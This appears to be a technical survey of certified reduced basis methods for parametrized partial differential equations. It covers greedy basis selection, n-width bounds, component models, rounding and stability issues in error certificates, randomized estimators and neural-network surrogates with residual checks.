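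In the wall example, a basis can meet the tolerance at every training point and still give large errors elsewhere. Suppose the training set contains only $m=0.9$, 1 and 1.1, and the tolerance on the output is 0.01. One snapshot at $m=1$ meets the tolerance, since the largest bound over the training set is 0.006. At $m=0.1$, however, the output is wrong by 7.36. The online bound for that query is 13.4, so the user knows not to rely on the answer.

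### How close a greedy basis comes to the best one

The greedy algorithm looks only one snapshot ahead, and in 2008 Rozza and colleagues had no proof that it would find a good basis. To judge it, we need to know how well the best possible basis of the same size would do. The Kolmogorov $n$-width measures this:

$$d_n=\min_{\dim W=n}\;\max_{\mu}\;\min_{w\in W}\|u(\mu)-w\| .$$

The worst error of an $n$-dimensional space $W$ is the largest distance from any solution to its closest approximation in $W$. The $n$-width is the smallest worst error that any choice of $W$ can achieve, including spaces not spanned by snapshots.

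*Reduced Basis Methods* (Ohlberger and Rave, 2015) gives an example with two solutions, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A greedy basis with one snapshot reproduces one of them and has an error of 1 for the other. The line spanned by $(1,1)$ has an error of 0.71 for both, which is the smallest worst-case error of any one-dimensional space, so $d_1=0.71$.

Let $\sigma_n$ be the worst error of the greedy space with $n$ snapshots. Buffa, Maday and colleagues proved that $\sigma_n$ is at most a constant times $n2^n d_n$. For 20 snapshots the factor $n2^n$ is about 21 million, so the bound is useful only if $d_n$ falls very fast. Binev and colleagues (2011) showed that if $d_n$ falls like a power of $n$, $\sigma_n$ falls at the same rate. If $d_n$ falls like $e^{-cn}$, they proved only that $\sigma_n$ falls like $e^{-c'\sqrt n}$.

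DeVore, Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2012), in *Greedy Algorithms for Reduced Bases in Banach Spaces*, closed most of this gap. If no solution is larger than 1, then

$$\sigma_{2n}\le\frac{\sqrt2}{\eta}\sqrt{d_n}.$$

The algorithm selects the solution with the largest error *bound*, which may not be the one with the largest error. The distance of the selected solution from the current space is still at least $\eta$ times the largest such distance, where $\eta\le1$.

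Their proof bounds, from below and above, the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the first $2n$ snapshots. This volume is the product of each snapshot's distance from the span of the earlier ones. The greedy rule makes each distance at least $\eta\sigma_{2n}$, so the volume is at least $(\eta\sigma_{2n})^{2n}$. Some $n$-dimensional space also comes within $d_n$ of every snapshot, so the box is thin in the remaining $n$ directions and its volume is at most $2^n d_n^{\,n}$. Comparing the two bounds gives the theorem.

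When $d_n$ falls like $e^{-cn}$, the greedy error therefore also falls exponentially, with an exponent of at least $c/8$, but the constants in the bound can be large. Ohlberger and Rave show that $\eta$ is at least the square of the smallest ratio of coercivity to continuity constant. For a thermal block whose conductivities vary between 0.1 and 10, this guarantees only $\eta\ge1/10{,}000$, so the factor in front of $\sqrt{d_n}$ could be as large as 14,000. Measured greedy errors are much smaller than this bound allows. The theorems also assume that the algorithm searches every permitted parameter value. If it searches only a finite training set, they cover only the solutions at the training values.

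### Fast decay for diffusion

A greedy basis is nearly as good as the best basis, but for some problems the best basis is also bad. The $n$-width falls quickly if the solution depends smoothly on the parameters, as *On the Optimality of Reduced-Order Models for Band Structure Computations* (2026) explains. For linear coercive problems with $Q$ affine terms, Ohlberger and Rave prove that

$$d_n\le C\,e^{-c\,n^{1/Q}} .$$

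In these problems, the solution near any parameter value is a convergent Taylor series in the $Q$ coefficients. Truncating the series at degree $K$ leaves an error of order $2^{-K}$ and uses on the order of $K^Q$ fixed functions, so $n$ functions allow a degree of about $n^{1/Q}$. If the coefficients are analytic functions of the parameters, the number of parameters can replace $Q$. With eight parameters, doubling $K$ would still take 256 times as many basis functions, but the error observed in the eight-parameter thermal block decayed far faster than this estimate.

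Smoothness in *space* matters much less. The temperature in a thermal block has a kink wherever two materials meet, but the kinks don't move as the conductivities change, so every snapshot has them in the same places as the new solution.

### Why no small basis fits a moving step

Suppose a sharp front travels along a pipe of length 1 at speed 1. At time $t$ the concentration is 1 behind the front, where $x<t$, and 0 ahead of it. A single number, the position of the front, describes each solution completely. But a linear combination of snapshots cannot produce a front at a new position. For example, averaging snapshots with fronts at 0.4 and 0.6 gives a concentration of one half between those points, not a single front at 0.5.

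No other linear basis does much better. Ohlberger and Rave divide the pipe into $2n$ equal cells and, for each cell, subtract the step at its left end from the step at its right end. This leaves a block of height 1 in that cell and zero elsewhere. The block's size, the square root of the integral of its square, is $1/\sqrt{2n}$. The $2n$ blocks don't overlap, so they are perpendicular to one another and span a $2n$-dimensional space. An $n$-dimensional space has only half as many dimensions, so it must miss at least one block by at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the block's size, which is $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

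Ohlberger and Rave give this number as a lower bound on $d_n$. However, the blocks are differences between solutions, not solutions. If a space approximated both steps to within $\varepsilon$, it would approximate their difference to within $2\varepsilon$, so the argument guarantees only half as much for the steps themselves:

$$d_n\ge\frac{1}{4\sqrt n} .$$

The rate is the same. It is also the best possible, because the functions that are constant on each of $n$ equal cells approximate every step to within $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Together, the two limits show how large a basis has to be:

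| Largest error allowed | Basis functions needed, at least | Basis functions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 62,500 | 250,000 |

Each tenfold gain in accuracy requires a hundred times as many basis functions. If the full-order model of the pipe has 1,000 grid cells, a reduced model with 625 unknowns and a dense matrix saves no computation. *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems* (2026) calls this limit the Kolmogorov barrier.

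Treating the whole history as one unknown helps only if the speed is fixed, because then there is only one history to store. If the speed is a parameter, the front traces a different line through space and time for each speed, and the $n^{-1/2}$ rate returns. In *Decay of the Kolmogorov N-width for wave problems*, Greif and Urban (2019) proved a lower bound with the same rate for the wave equation, $d_n\ge1/(4\sqrt n)$, which holds even for complete histories. Their initial state jumps from 1 to $-1$ at the midpoint of an interval, and the jump splits into two smaller ones that move apart at the wave speed, which is the parameter.

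Greif and Urban note that a similar construction works for a steep but continuous front. The error decays slowly until the basis has enough functions to resolve the front's width, then decays faster. A thin flame or a sharp pulse can therefore be almost as hard to compress as a true jump. Overcoming the barrier requires an approximation that is nonlinear in its coefficients, such as one that shifts a snapshot along with the front or uses a neural network to turn coefficients into a solution.

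### The certificate on a problem that does not compress

The proof that the error is at most $\|r\|/\beta$ never assumes that the basis is good. On a transport problem the bound can even be exact. Let $e$ be the error of a reduced model for a front moving at speed $\mu$. Multiply the equation by a test function $v$ that vanishes at the final time and at the outflow end, and integrate by parts:

$$r(v)=-\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 e\,(v_t+\mu v_x)\,dx\,dt .$$

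If we measure the size of $v$ by that of $v_t+\mu v_x$, the dual norm of the residual is at most the size of the error $e$. The two are equal because we can always solve $v_t+\mu v_x=-e$ for $v$ by following the flow backwards, so the effectivity is 1.

Suppose the reduced model has 100 basis functions and the speed can be anything from 0 to 1. Repeating the block argument for this family of solutions shows that the error is at least 0.018 for some speed, and the certificate equals the error at that speed. Adding basis functions would reduce the error only slowly, but the user always knows how large it is. However, this norm changes with $\mu$, which makes it harder to split its computation into offline and online stages. Dahmen, Plesken and Welper (2014) designed reduced models for transport problems around norms adapted to the equation.

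A large bound is harder to interpret in a standard norm. Suppose a substance drifts at speed 1 along a unit interval and diffuses with a coefficient of 0.001. If we measure errors by their gradients, the coercivity constant is 0.001 and the effectivity can reach about 320. With a bound of 30%, the true error could then be anywhere from about 0.1% to 30%. Ohlberger and Rave warn that a large ratio of continuity to coercivity can make the reduced basis method infeasible in practice, even when the $n$-width eventually falls fast.

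### Splitting the parameter range

Even a problem that compresses well may need a large basis if its parameters vary widely. *An “hp” Certified Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Elliptic Partial Differential Equations* (Eftang, Patera and Ronquist, 2010) divides the parameter range into smaller regions and builds a separate basis for each. The term "hp" comes from finite elements, where "h" refers to using smaller elements and "p" to using more functions on each element.

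The method splits a parameter region in two by assigning each parameter value to the nearer of two anchor points, then splits the resulting regions the same way. Error bounds guide the choice of anchors, and a greedy algorithm then builds the basis within each final region. Online, the method finds the region that contains the query and uses only that region's basis. Halving the number of basis functions cuts the computation needed to solve the reduced system by a factor of about eight and to evaluate the residual norm by a factor of four. In a test with convection and diffusion, the method was considerably faster online than a single basis, but its offline stage required considerably more computation.

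*A Two-Step Certified Reduced Basis Method* reduces the offline computation by first building one large reduced model, which then replaces the full-order model during the splitting and when building the local bases. A certificate relative to the full-order model must also include the error of this intermediate model. Eftang, Knezevic and Patera used the POD-greedy method to extend the splitting to time-dependent problems in *An hp Certified Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic Partial Differential Equations*.

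Splitting does not remove the Kolmogorov barrier. For the moving step, splitting time into 25 intervals would reduce the minimum number of functions needed for an error of 0.01 from 625 to 25 per interval, but the offline stage would still have to compute and store at least 625 in total. Ohlberger and Rave prove that this limit on the total applies to any method that chooses among several small linear spaces, because together those spaces span one large space. They think the approach may be feasible in one space dimension, where a single simulation takes the front through all its positions, but would require a prohibitive amount of computation in higher dimensions.

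### Assembling large systems from components

A ship or an offshore platform may have hundreds of parameters, such as the thickness of each plate and the damage at each joint. No training set could cover their combinations. *A Static condensation Reduced Basis Element method* (Phuong Huynh, Knezevic and Patera, 2013) therefore builds reduced models of individual components instead of the whole structure. The components come from a library, have a few parameters each, and connect at shared surfaces called ports.

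In a single component, let $u_I$ be the interior unknowns and $u_P$ the unknowns at the ports. The interior equations are

$$A_{II}u_I+A_{IP}u_P=f_I .$$

Static condensation eliminates the interior unknowns $u_I$ by solving the interior equations for them and substituting the result into the port equations. Adding up the contributions of all components leaves a much smaller system, $Su_P=F$, for the port unknowns $u_P$ alone.

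Most of the computing time goes into solving each component's interior equations, once for the load and once for every unknown at the component's ports. Each solve depends only on that component's parameters, so a small reduced basis can replace it. A structure with 200 components and three parameters per component has 600 parameters, but each greedy search covers at most three. Users can also rearrange the components without repeating the offline stage.

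Each reduced interior solve has its own error bound, and the method combines these into a bound for the whole system. Suppose two heat-conducting parts meet at one port, where one unit of heat enters, and their far ends are held at temperature zero. The port temperature $p$ satisfies $Sp=1$, where $S$ is the sum of the two conductances. If the component models give conductances of 1 and 3, each with a certified error of at most 0.01, the estimate is $p=0.25$. The true $S$ differs from 4 by at most 0.02, so the residual is at most $0.02\times0.25=0.005$. Dividing this by the smallest possible $S$, 3.98, bounds the error in $p$ by 0.0013.

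With many ports, $S$ is a matrix, and its smallest eigenvalue replaces 3.98. In a chain of identical heat-conducting parts with one end at a fixed temperature, this eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 90 when the chain grows from 10 parts to 100. A long chain therefore needs much more accurate component models to keep the same bound.

### Component models in industry

Component models are well suited to digital twins, which are models of a particular machine or structure that engineers keep updating with sensor and inspection data. *Digital Twin for Wind Energy* (2024) gives timings for the structure of a wind turbine:

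| Method | Unknowns in the final system | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full finite element model | 1,222,380 | 471 s |
| Condensed, with full-order components | 288 | 72.1 s |
| Condensed, with reduced components | 288 | 6.9 s |

Recovering the displacements inside the components raises the last figure to 12.4 seconds. The comparison is rough because the reduced and full-order models ran in different software. ECMI's *Trondheim. Affinization of Reduced Basis Methods* (2026) describes a similar model of a jacket, the steel lattice under an offshore turbine, in which the wall thickness of some braces varies from 1 to 10 centimetres. Cubic polynomials fitted to the finite element matrices provide the affine form, so the user doesn't need to know how the thickness enters the equations. Four basis functions were enough for an accurate component model. A rigorous certificate would also have to account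 for the error of the polynomial fit.

The clearest case of commercial use is Akselos, a Lausanne company. David Knezevic, who co-invented the component method, is also named as an inventor on its patents. Akselos (2026) describes three-dimensional reduced basis models of entire industrial assets, which operators use to assess a structure in its current condition and to run "what if" scenarios. Its slides list "a posteriori error estimators" among the features that help the models comply with engineering standards.

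The company's patents use the more cautious term "error indicator", which need not be a proven upper bound on the error. *Methods and systems for component-based reduced order modeling* covers such an indicator for the components of a digital twin, and in the version by Knezevic and Sabbey (2025), the software adds basis functions when the indicator exceeds a tolerance. There is therefore public evidence that industry uses component models with automatic error checks, but none that operators receive the rigorous system-level bounds of the 2013 method.

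## 2010 to 2019: what the certificate leaves out

Even when software evaluates the full residual bound, the number it reports may not be a valid error bound. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a true lower bound on the stability constant, and it bounds only the error relative to a full-order model, which may itself be inaccurate. During the 2010s, numerical analysts worked out how much these limitations matter and what it takes to remove them.

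### Bounds relative to the exact solution

Suppose a rod of length 1 generates heat uniformly, so that $-u''=1$, and both ends stay at temperature zero. The exact average temperature is $1/12\approx0.0833$. A finite element model with two elements has one unknown, the temperature at the midpoint, and gives an average of 0.0625. A reduced model with one snapshot reproduces this finite element model exactly. Its residual is zero, so the standard certificate gives an error bound of zero, although the average temperature is 25% too low.

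Yano (2015), in *A Reduced Basis Method with Exact-Solution Certificates for Steady Symmetric Coercive Equations*, points out that users often don't rigorously check the full-order model's accuracy, which may be poor near a singularity, such as the stress singularity at a clamped corner. Using an extremely fine mesh to be safe adds a lot of computation to the offline stage.

Yano's method instead bounds the exact solution from both sides. In the rod, the average temperature is a compliant output, so Galerkin projection can only underestimate it. For an upper bound, take any heat flow $q$ that balances the source, which here means $q'=1$. The true heat flow is $-u'$, and integrating by parts gives

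$$0\le\int_0^1(q+u')^2dx=\int_0^1q^2dx-2\int_0^1u\,dx+\int_0^1(u')^2dx=\int_0^1q^2dx-\int_0^1u\,dx .$$

The average temperature is therefore at most the integral of $q^2$. The guess $q=x-0.4$ gives 0.0933, so the true average lies between 0.0625 and 0.0933. Computing these limits requires neither the exact solution nor a stability constant. The gap between the two limits also bounds the squared energy error of the whole temperature field.

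In two or three dimensions, finding a balanced flow takes a special finite element computation, which Yano does offline for every snapshot. The online stage can then combine these flows, because if each balances the same source, so does any combination whose weights add up to 1. It solves $N+1$ equations to find the combination that gives the tightest error bound.

Yano tested the method on an elastic beam, clamped at one end, with a length between 2 and 8 times its height. The table gives the largest gap between the two energy bounds, relative to the energy:

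| Full-order unknowns | 2 snapshots | 3 snapshots | 5 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2,425 | 5.2% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| 148,417 | 5.1% | 0.030% | 0.016% |

On the coarsest mesh, snapshots beyond the third barely reduce the gap, because the remaining gap comes from the mesh. A standard certificate would have kept shrinking with more snapshots. Since energy is quadratic in the displacement, the smallest gap, 0.016%, limits the relative error of the displacement field to about 1.2%.

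The method applies only to symmetric coercive equations. The sources and boundary loads must also be polynomials on each element, because otherwise the computed flow can't balance them exactly. The online stage may also need many affine terms.

Other methods cover more equations but need more components. *A Minimum-Residual Mixed Reduced Basis Method* (Yano, 2016) bounds the residual against all admissible functions, not only finite element functions, and treats a flow problem with a corner singularity. Its offline stage refines the mesh while adding snapshots. Turning the residual bound into an error bound still requires a lower bound on the inf-sup constant. *A reduced basis method with an exact solution certificate and spatio-parameter adaptivity* (Yano, 2017) obtains the stability constant for elasticity by combining an eigenvalue bound with the successive constraint method. *Reduced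 Basis Methods with Adaptive Snapshot Computations* (Ali, Steih and Urban, 2014) replaces the fixed mesh with adaptive wavelets and estimates the error relative to the exact solution, using a computed substitute for the residual norm.

With an exact-solution certificate, the greedy algorithm can also fail to stop. Zhang explains that on a fixed mesh, adding snapshots cannot reduce the certificate below the discretisation error. In the least squares method, the squared total error is exactly the sum of the squared discretisation error and the squared reduction error. If the tolerance is smaller than the discretisation error, the algorithm has to refine the mesh.

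### Rounding errors

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. For the two-layer wall with one snapshot, the squared residual norm has two equivalent forms:

$$\|r\|^2=(1-c)^2+(1-mc)^2=2-2c(1+m)+c^2(1+m^2).$$

The fast online stage uses the expanded form on the right. Close to the snapshot, where $m$ and $c$ are both near 1, it computes roughly $2-4+2$. The terms carry rounding errors of about $10^{-16}$, and so does their sum, even if the true value is $10^{-20}$. Taking the square root turns this into an error of $10^{-8}$ in the residual norm. Below that level, the computed bound may be far too large or far too small, and if the sum is negative, it has no real square root. The form on the left subtracts before squaring, which avoids most of this error.

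Casenave, Ern and Lelièvre (2012), in *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator*, showed that the worst-case rounding error in the expanded norm is at least $2\|f\|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\|f\|$ is the dual norm of the load and $\varepsilon$ is the machine precision. The error bound divides this norm by the stability constant, so a small constant magnifies the rounding error. For a one-dimensional diffusion problem with a stability constant of at least 1, the bound stopped decreasing at $10^{-7}$ with only seven snapshots, while a direct evaluation reached $10^{-14}$. For sound scattering off a sphere, with an inf-sup constant of about $10^{-6}$, it stopped decreasing at $10^{-4}$. Some industrial codes use single precision for speed, which limits the bound to about $10^{-4}$ even when the constant is close to 1.

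A floor of $10^{-7}$ rarely matters to an engineer who needs three correct digits. It matters more for nonlinear problems, where the existence test may require a very small residual before it gives any bound. Output bounds that multiply two residual norms are less sensitive, because their rounding error scales with $\varepsilon$ rather than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The simplest fix is to compute the stored inner products and the online sum with about twice as many digits. *Accurate a posteriori error evaluation in the reduced basis method* (2012) confirmed that quadruple precision works, but current processors are built for double precision and run quadruple precision more slowly.

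Casenave and colleagues found a way to stay in double precision. The expanded formula is a weighted sum of products of online coefficients, and the weights don't depend on the query. If the list of products for a new query is a combination of the lists at some sample parameters, the squared residual norm is the same combination of the squared norms at those samples, already calculated accurately offline. Empirical interpolation chooses the samples. In the diffusion problem, 23 samples could represent lists of 225 products, and the bound again reached $10^{-14}$. But the interpolation is approximate, and knowing its error does not directly give a limit on the error in the bound. The offline stage must also recalculate every sample norm whenever the basis grows.

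In *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (2014), Buhr, Engwer and colleagues removed the need for interpolation by extending the left-hand form of the wall formula to any number of functions. Offline, they construct an orthonormal basis for the functions that make up the residual and store each function's coordinates in it. Online, they add up the coordinates and then square the totals. The operation counts are of the same order as for the expanded formula. However, the basis must be orthonormal to very high accuracy, so they repeat the orthogonalisation of each vector, up to four times in practice.

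They compared the two formulas on a thermal block with four variable conductivities and 500,000 triangles:

| Basis functions | Largest effectivity, expanded formula | Largest effectivity, orthonormal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 320,000 | 4.3 |
| 35 | 2,100,000 | 4.2 |

Rounding made the bound too large in this test, so nobody would have accepted a bad answer, but it still harmed the reduced model. With the expanded formula, the greedy algorithm eventually chose snapshots according to rounding noise, and the final basis was about 10,000 times less accurate than the one built with the stable formula.

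Neither repair accounts for every rounding error. A proof that also covered rounding would need something like interval arithmetic, which stores lower and upper limits for each number instead of one rounded value.

### Guessed stability constants

The successive constraint method gives a proven lower bound on the stability constant, but Smetana, Zahm and Patera (2018), in *Randomized residual-based error estimators for parametrized equations*, describe it as usually computationally demanding and sometimes pessimistic. Interpolating the constant from a few parameter values, or using a plausible guess, takes less computation but does not generally give a proven lower bound.

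Interpolating the inf-sup constant between sampled parameters can make an error bound invalid. For example, sound in a tube can be modeled by $-u''-k^2u=f$ on an interval of length 1, with $u=0$ at both ends. If errors are measured by their gradients, the inf-sup constant is 0.49 at $k^2=5$ and 0.52 at $k^2=15$, so linear interpolation gives 0.51 at $k^2=10$. The true value there is 0.013, because the first resonance is nearby, at $k^2=\pi^2\approx9.87$. An error bound that uses the interpolated value could be 38 times smaller than the actual error, and the two sampled values would not reveal the problem.

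No survey appears to have counted how often published or commercial models rely on such values. The temptation to guess probably varies with the problem. The min-theta bound makes guessing unnecessary for a thermal block, but there is no such shortcut for acoustics or fluid flow. Leaving the constant out is harmless if the residual is used only to choose snapshots, as in the acoustics test by Smetana and colleagues.

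*Symbol-Based Residual Certification of Reduced and Neural Surrogates for Tempered-Fractional CGMY Pricing* (Damircheli, 2026) certifies reduced models for the price of a stock option. An earlier version estimated the smallest eigenvalue numerically. The new version proves a lower bound using an explicit formula for the matrix, which is possible because every row contains the same entries, shifted by one place. The certified reduced model takes 3% of the time of a direct solve and was sufficient for 99.8% of 10,000 queries; the rest needed a slower full-order bound. No result was wrongly accepted among the 414 queries for which Damircheli had a reference solution. The certificate bounds only the error relative to the solution of the discretised equation, and the comparison with the exact price is still empirical.

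### Bounds that hold with high probability

Smetana and colleagues avoid the stability constant by accepting a small, known probability of failure. Their starting point is a fact about random vectors. If the entries of $Z$ are independent standard normal numbers, then $(Z^{\mathsf T}e)^2$ equals $\|e\|^2$ on average for any fixed vector $e$. (For other norms, they change the covariance of $Z$.) A user doesn't know the error $e$, but does know the residual $r=Ae$, so

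$$Z^{\mathsf T}e=Z^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}r=Y^{\mathsf T}r,\qquad\text{where }A^{\mathsf T}Y=Z .$$

Each $Y$ is the solution of an adjoint problem with a random right-hand side. With $K$ independent random vectors, the error estimate is

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(Y_i^{\mathsf T}r)^2}\,.$$

In the two-unknown example with $A=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, the ordinary bound is 1 for both guesses, $(1,0)$ and $(0.99,1)$. With $Y=(Z_1,\,100Z_2)$, $Y^{\mathsf T}r$ is $Z_2$ for the first guess, typically about 1, and $0.01Z_1$ for the second, typically about 0.01. These match the true errors. The random estimate is sharper because it uses the direction of the residual as well as its length.

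The guarantee covers a finite set of queries. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error lies between $\Delta/w$ and $w\Delta$ for *every* query in the set, provided that $w>\sqrt e\approx1.65$ and

$$K\ge\frac{\ln(\text{number of queries})+\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(w/\sqrt e)},\qquad K\ge3 .$$

The size of the full-order model doesn't appear in this condition. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, the required numbers of random vectors are:

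| Queries | $w=2$ | $w=4$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 19 | 9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 155 | 34 | 17 |

A cautious user would report $w\Delta$ as the bound. When the guarantee holds, $w\Delta$ is at most $w^2$ times the true error (16 times for $w=4$), however badly conditioned the equations are. The ordinary residual bound has no such fixed limit on how far it can exceed the true error.

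The probability is over the draw of the random vectors, which happens once, offline. In conformal prediction, the probability also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Here the queries can be as unusual as the user likes, but the set of queries must not depend on the draw. If an optimiser chooses each query after seeing earlier estimates, the set has to include every parameter value it might visit, and the theorem doesn't cover a continuous range of parameters. After an unlucky draw, repeating the same queries gives the same misleading estimates.

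In the fast version, Smetana and colleagues also use a reduced model for the adjoint problems, because solving them in full for each query would take as long as solving the original problem. This widens the interval by a factor $\alpha$, the largest ratio, in either direction, between the estimates with exact and reduced adjoints. Finding $\alpha$ exactly would require full-order solutions at every parameter value, so they check it only on a training set, against a larger reduced model. They recommend stopping when 97.5% to 99% of the training values meet the tolerance. The stated failure probability doesn't include the chance that $\alpha$ is larger outside that set. They also give a version that bounds the adjoint residuals instead, but with a million unknowns it would need relative residuals below about $10^{-3}$ for all parameters, which they consider too demanding in practice.

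They tested the fast version on an acoustics problem with 10,100 unknowns and many resonances, where stability constants are especially troublesome. In 100 repetitions with fresh random vectors and 10,000 queries each, the ratio of the estimate to the true error always stayed within the predicted interval. Keeping the estimate within a factor of about 20 of the true error required an adjoint basis a little more than half the size of the original reduced basis, while a factor of 2 or 3 required one about twice as large. *Randomized residual-based error estimators for the Proper Generalized Decomposition approximation* (2019) extends the approach to a different type of reduced model, in which the solution is a sum of products of simpler functions.

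### Conditions for calling a model certified

The word "certified" fits a reduced model's answer only if every condition that applies to it holds:

| Part of the calculation | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The error relative to the exact solution has its own bound, or the certificate claims only the distance to the full-order model | A small bound can hide a large discretisation error |
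| Approximated coefficients | The bound includes a proven limit on the interpolation error | The bound applies to a slightly different equation |
| Stability constant | A proof shows that the value used is no larger than the true constant for this query | The number is an error indicator |
| Nonlinear equations | The query passes the existence test, if the bound relies on one | There is no bound |
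| Arithmetic | Rounding errors are much smaller than the bound, or the bound includes them | The last digits, or the whole number, may be noise |
| Random vectors | The queries belong to a finite set that doesn't depend on the draw, and $\alpha$ has a proven limit | The stated failure probability may be too low |

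## 2018 to 2026: neural networks inside a reduced model

The residual bound holds however the reduced model finds its coefficients, because the proof uses only the equation and the approximate solution. A neural network can therefore predict the coefficients in place of Galerkin projection. Numerical analysts began using networks this way in 2018, at first without a certificate.

### Certifying predicted coefficients

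Suppose a network returns the coefficients $\hat c_n$ for a query $\mu$, so that the answer is $\hat u=\sum_n\hat c_n\zeta_n$ for basis functions $\zeta_n$. For a coercive problem,

$$\|u-\hat u\|_X\le\frac{\|r\|}{\alpha_{LB}},\qquad r(v)=f(v)-a(\hat u,v;\mu).$$

The fast online formula for $\|r\|$ works for any coefficients, including the network's. The effectivity is still at most $\gamma/\alpha_{LB}$. However, the network does not guarantee the best combination of basis functions, as projection does for symmetric problems.

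Using a network to predict the weights also loses the squared effect for outputs, which relied on the residual vanishing on every basis function. For the two-layer wall at $m=2$ with two snapshots, projection is exact. If a network returns both weights 1% too large, the left temperature is 1.515 instead of 1.5. The output bound for projected models, $\|r\|^2/\alpha_{LB}$, gives 0.0002, but the true error is 0.015, which is 75 times larger. Software that kept this formula after switching to a network would issue false certificates. The general bound, which multiplies the field bound by the largest ratio of output to norm, gives 0.020 and is valid.

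For compliant outputs, a small correction restores the squared effect. Any approximation $\hat u$ satisfies

$$s-f(\hat u)=a(e,e;\mu)+r(\hat u),$$

and the last term takes only the small online matrices to compute. In the example it is $-0.01515$. Adding it to the predicted output gives 1.49985, whose error of 0.00015 is within the bound of 0.0002. This is the adjoint correction from the linear theory, with the network's own answer as the approximate adjoint.

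A network helps little with a linear steady problem with 20 unknowns, because solving the small system takes less time than computing the error bound. It can help more when the equations are nonlinear, when a code does not give access to its matrices, or when the reduced model must take thousands of sequential time steps.

Hesthaven and Ubbiali (2018) designed the method in *Non-intrusive reduced order modeling of nonlinear problems using neural networks* for nonlinear steady problems. They extracted a basis from full-order solutions by POD and trained a network to map parameters to the coefficients. As *Bifidelity data-assisted neural networks in nonintrusive reduced-order modeling* (2019) explains, the online stage no longer has to project the full-order equations. But without the equations there is no residual, so users had to judge accuracy from test solutions.

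### A hierarchy of three models

Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues (2022), in *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs*, put the residual back. They treat time-dependent linear problems such as heat conduction and combine three models, trying the fastest first. For each query with tolerance $\varepsilon$, the software does the following:

1. The learned model predicts the coefficients at all time steps, and the software computes the error bound. If the bound is at most $\varepsilon$, it returns this answer.
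2. Otherwise, it solves the reduced basis model and computes that bound. If this one is at most $\varepsilon$, it returns the answer and saves the coefficients as training data.
3. Otherwise, it runs the full-order model, adds the main patterns of the new solution history to the basis, retrains the learned model, and returns the answer of the enlarged reduced basis model.

The basis starts out empty and is built from snapshots computed for the queries that need them, so there is no separate offline stage. Every output is within $\varepsilon$ of the full-order model's output. A badly trained network makes the process slower but not less accurate, so the process can start with very little training data.

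They tested the hierarchy on two problems. The first was to find the mean and variance of the temperature in one room of a building when the conductivities of eight walls and eight doors and the output of twelve heaters varied at random. The learned model for this problem was a neural network. In the second, an optimiser adjusted two parameters of a reacting flow until the outlet concentration matched a given curve. Here the learned model was a kernel method, which adds up bell-shaped functions centred on selected training points.

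| | Room temperature | Reacting flow |
|---|---|---|
| Full-order unknowns | 321,206 | 2,051,841 |
| Queries | 10,000 | 157 |
| Needed the full-order model | 12 (0.1%) | 4 (3%) |
| Answered by the reduced basis | about 800 (8%) | 22 (14%) |
| Answered by the learned model | about 9,200 (92%) | 131 (83%) |

The approximate counts follow from the acceptance rates that Haasdonk and colleagues report. The network's predictions passed the check for 36% of queries after its first training, 59% after the second and 98% after the third.

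In the room problem, a query took on average 216 seconds with the full-order model, 4.9 with the reduced basis and 2.1 with the network. The network was only about twice as fast as the reduced basis because the software still has to compute a residual for every time step, although it can process many steps in parallel. Most of the time saved comes from the reduced basis. Based on these averages, 10,000 queries would take 25 days with the full-order model, about 14 hours with the reduced basis alone and about 9 hours with the whole hierarchy, including 1.7 hours of training.

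The flow problem took 24 hours instead of an estimated 22 days. Training the learned model took about as much time as the model saved, so a hierarchy without it would have been about as fast on this problem, though nobody could have known this in advance.

A certificate also doesn't show how much accuracy an optimiser needs. On a coarser version of the flow problem, the optimiser failed to converge with a tolerance of 0.015 but converged with 0.0125. Haasdonk and colleagues therefore began with a loose tolerance and divided it by ten whenever progress stalled, which happened once.

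The basis only grows, so the reduced model and both error bounds become slower to evaluate with each full-order solve. If a small basis cannot approximate the solutions well, most queries need the full-order model. The answers are still accurate, but the hierarchy no longer saves time.

### A training loss that controls the error

The residual can also serve as the training objective. Many neural solvers minimise the squared residual of the equation plus a penalty for violating the boundary conditions. Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2025) point out in *Variationally correct operator learning* that a small loss of this kind does not guarantee a small error.

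The boundary penalty is too weak to control the energy error. For steady heat conduction in the strip $0<x<2\pi$, $y>0$, with zero temperature on all edges, the true temperature is zero everywhere. The guess $\hat u=\varepsilon\sin(nx)\,e^{-ny}$ satisfies the equation exactly inside the strip and violates the boundary condition only on the bottom edge. The usual penalty, the integral of $\hat u^2$ along that edge, is $\pi\varepsilon^2$. The squared energy error, the integral of the squared temperature gradient over the strip, is $n\pi\varepsilon^2$. The squared error is therefore $n$ times the penalty, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large, so no constant multiple of this loss bounds the squared error.

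The interior term, by contrast, can be large even when the error is small, because it measures second derivatives. An accurate finite element solution has kinks between its elements, which make this term infinite.

Qiu and colleagues instead use a first-order least-squares loss. They treat the flux $\sigma=p\nabla u$ as a second unknown, where $p$ is the conductivity, and split the equation $-\nabla\cdot(p\nabla u)=f$ into two equations with only first derivatives. The loss is

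$$\mathcal L=\|\hat\sigma-p\nabla\hat u\|^2+\|\nabla\cdot\hat\sigma+f\|^2 ,$$

where the norms are ordinary integrals of squares. They prove that it lies between two fixed multiples of the squared error, measured in a norm that includes the gradient of $u$ and the divergence of $\sigma$.

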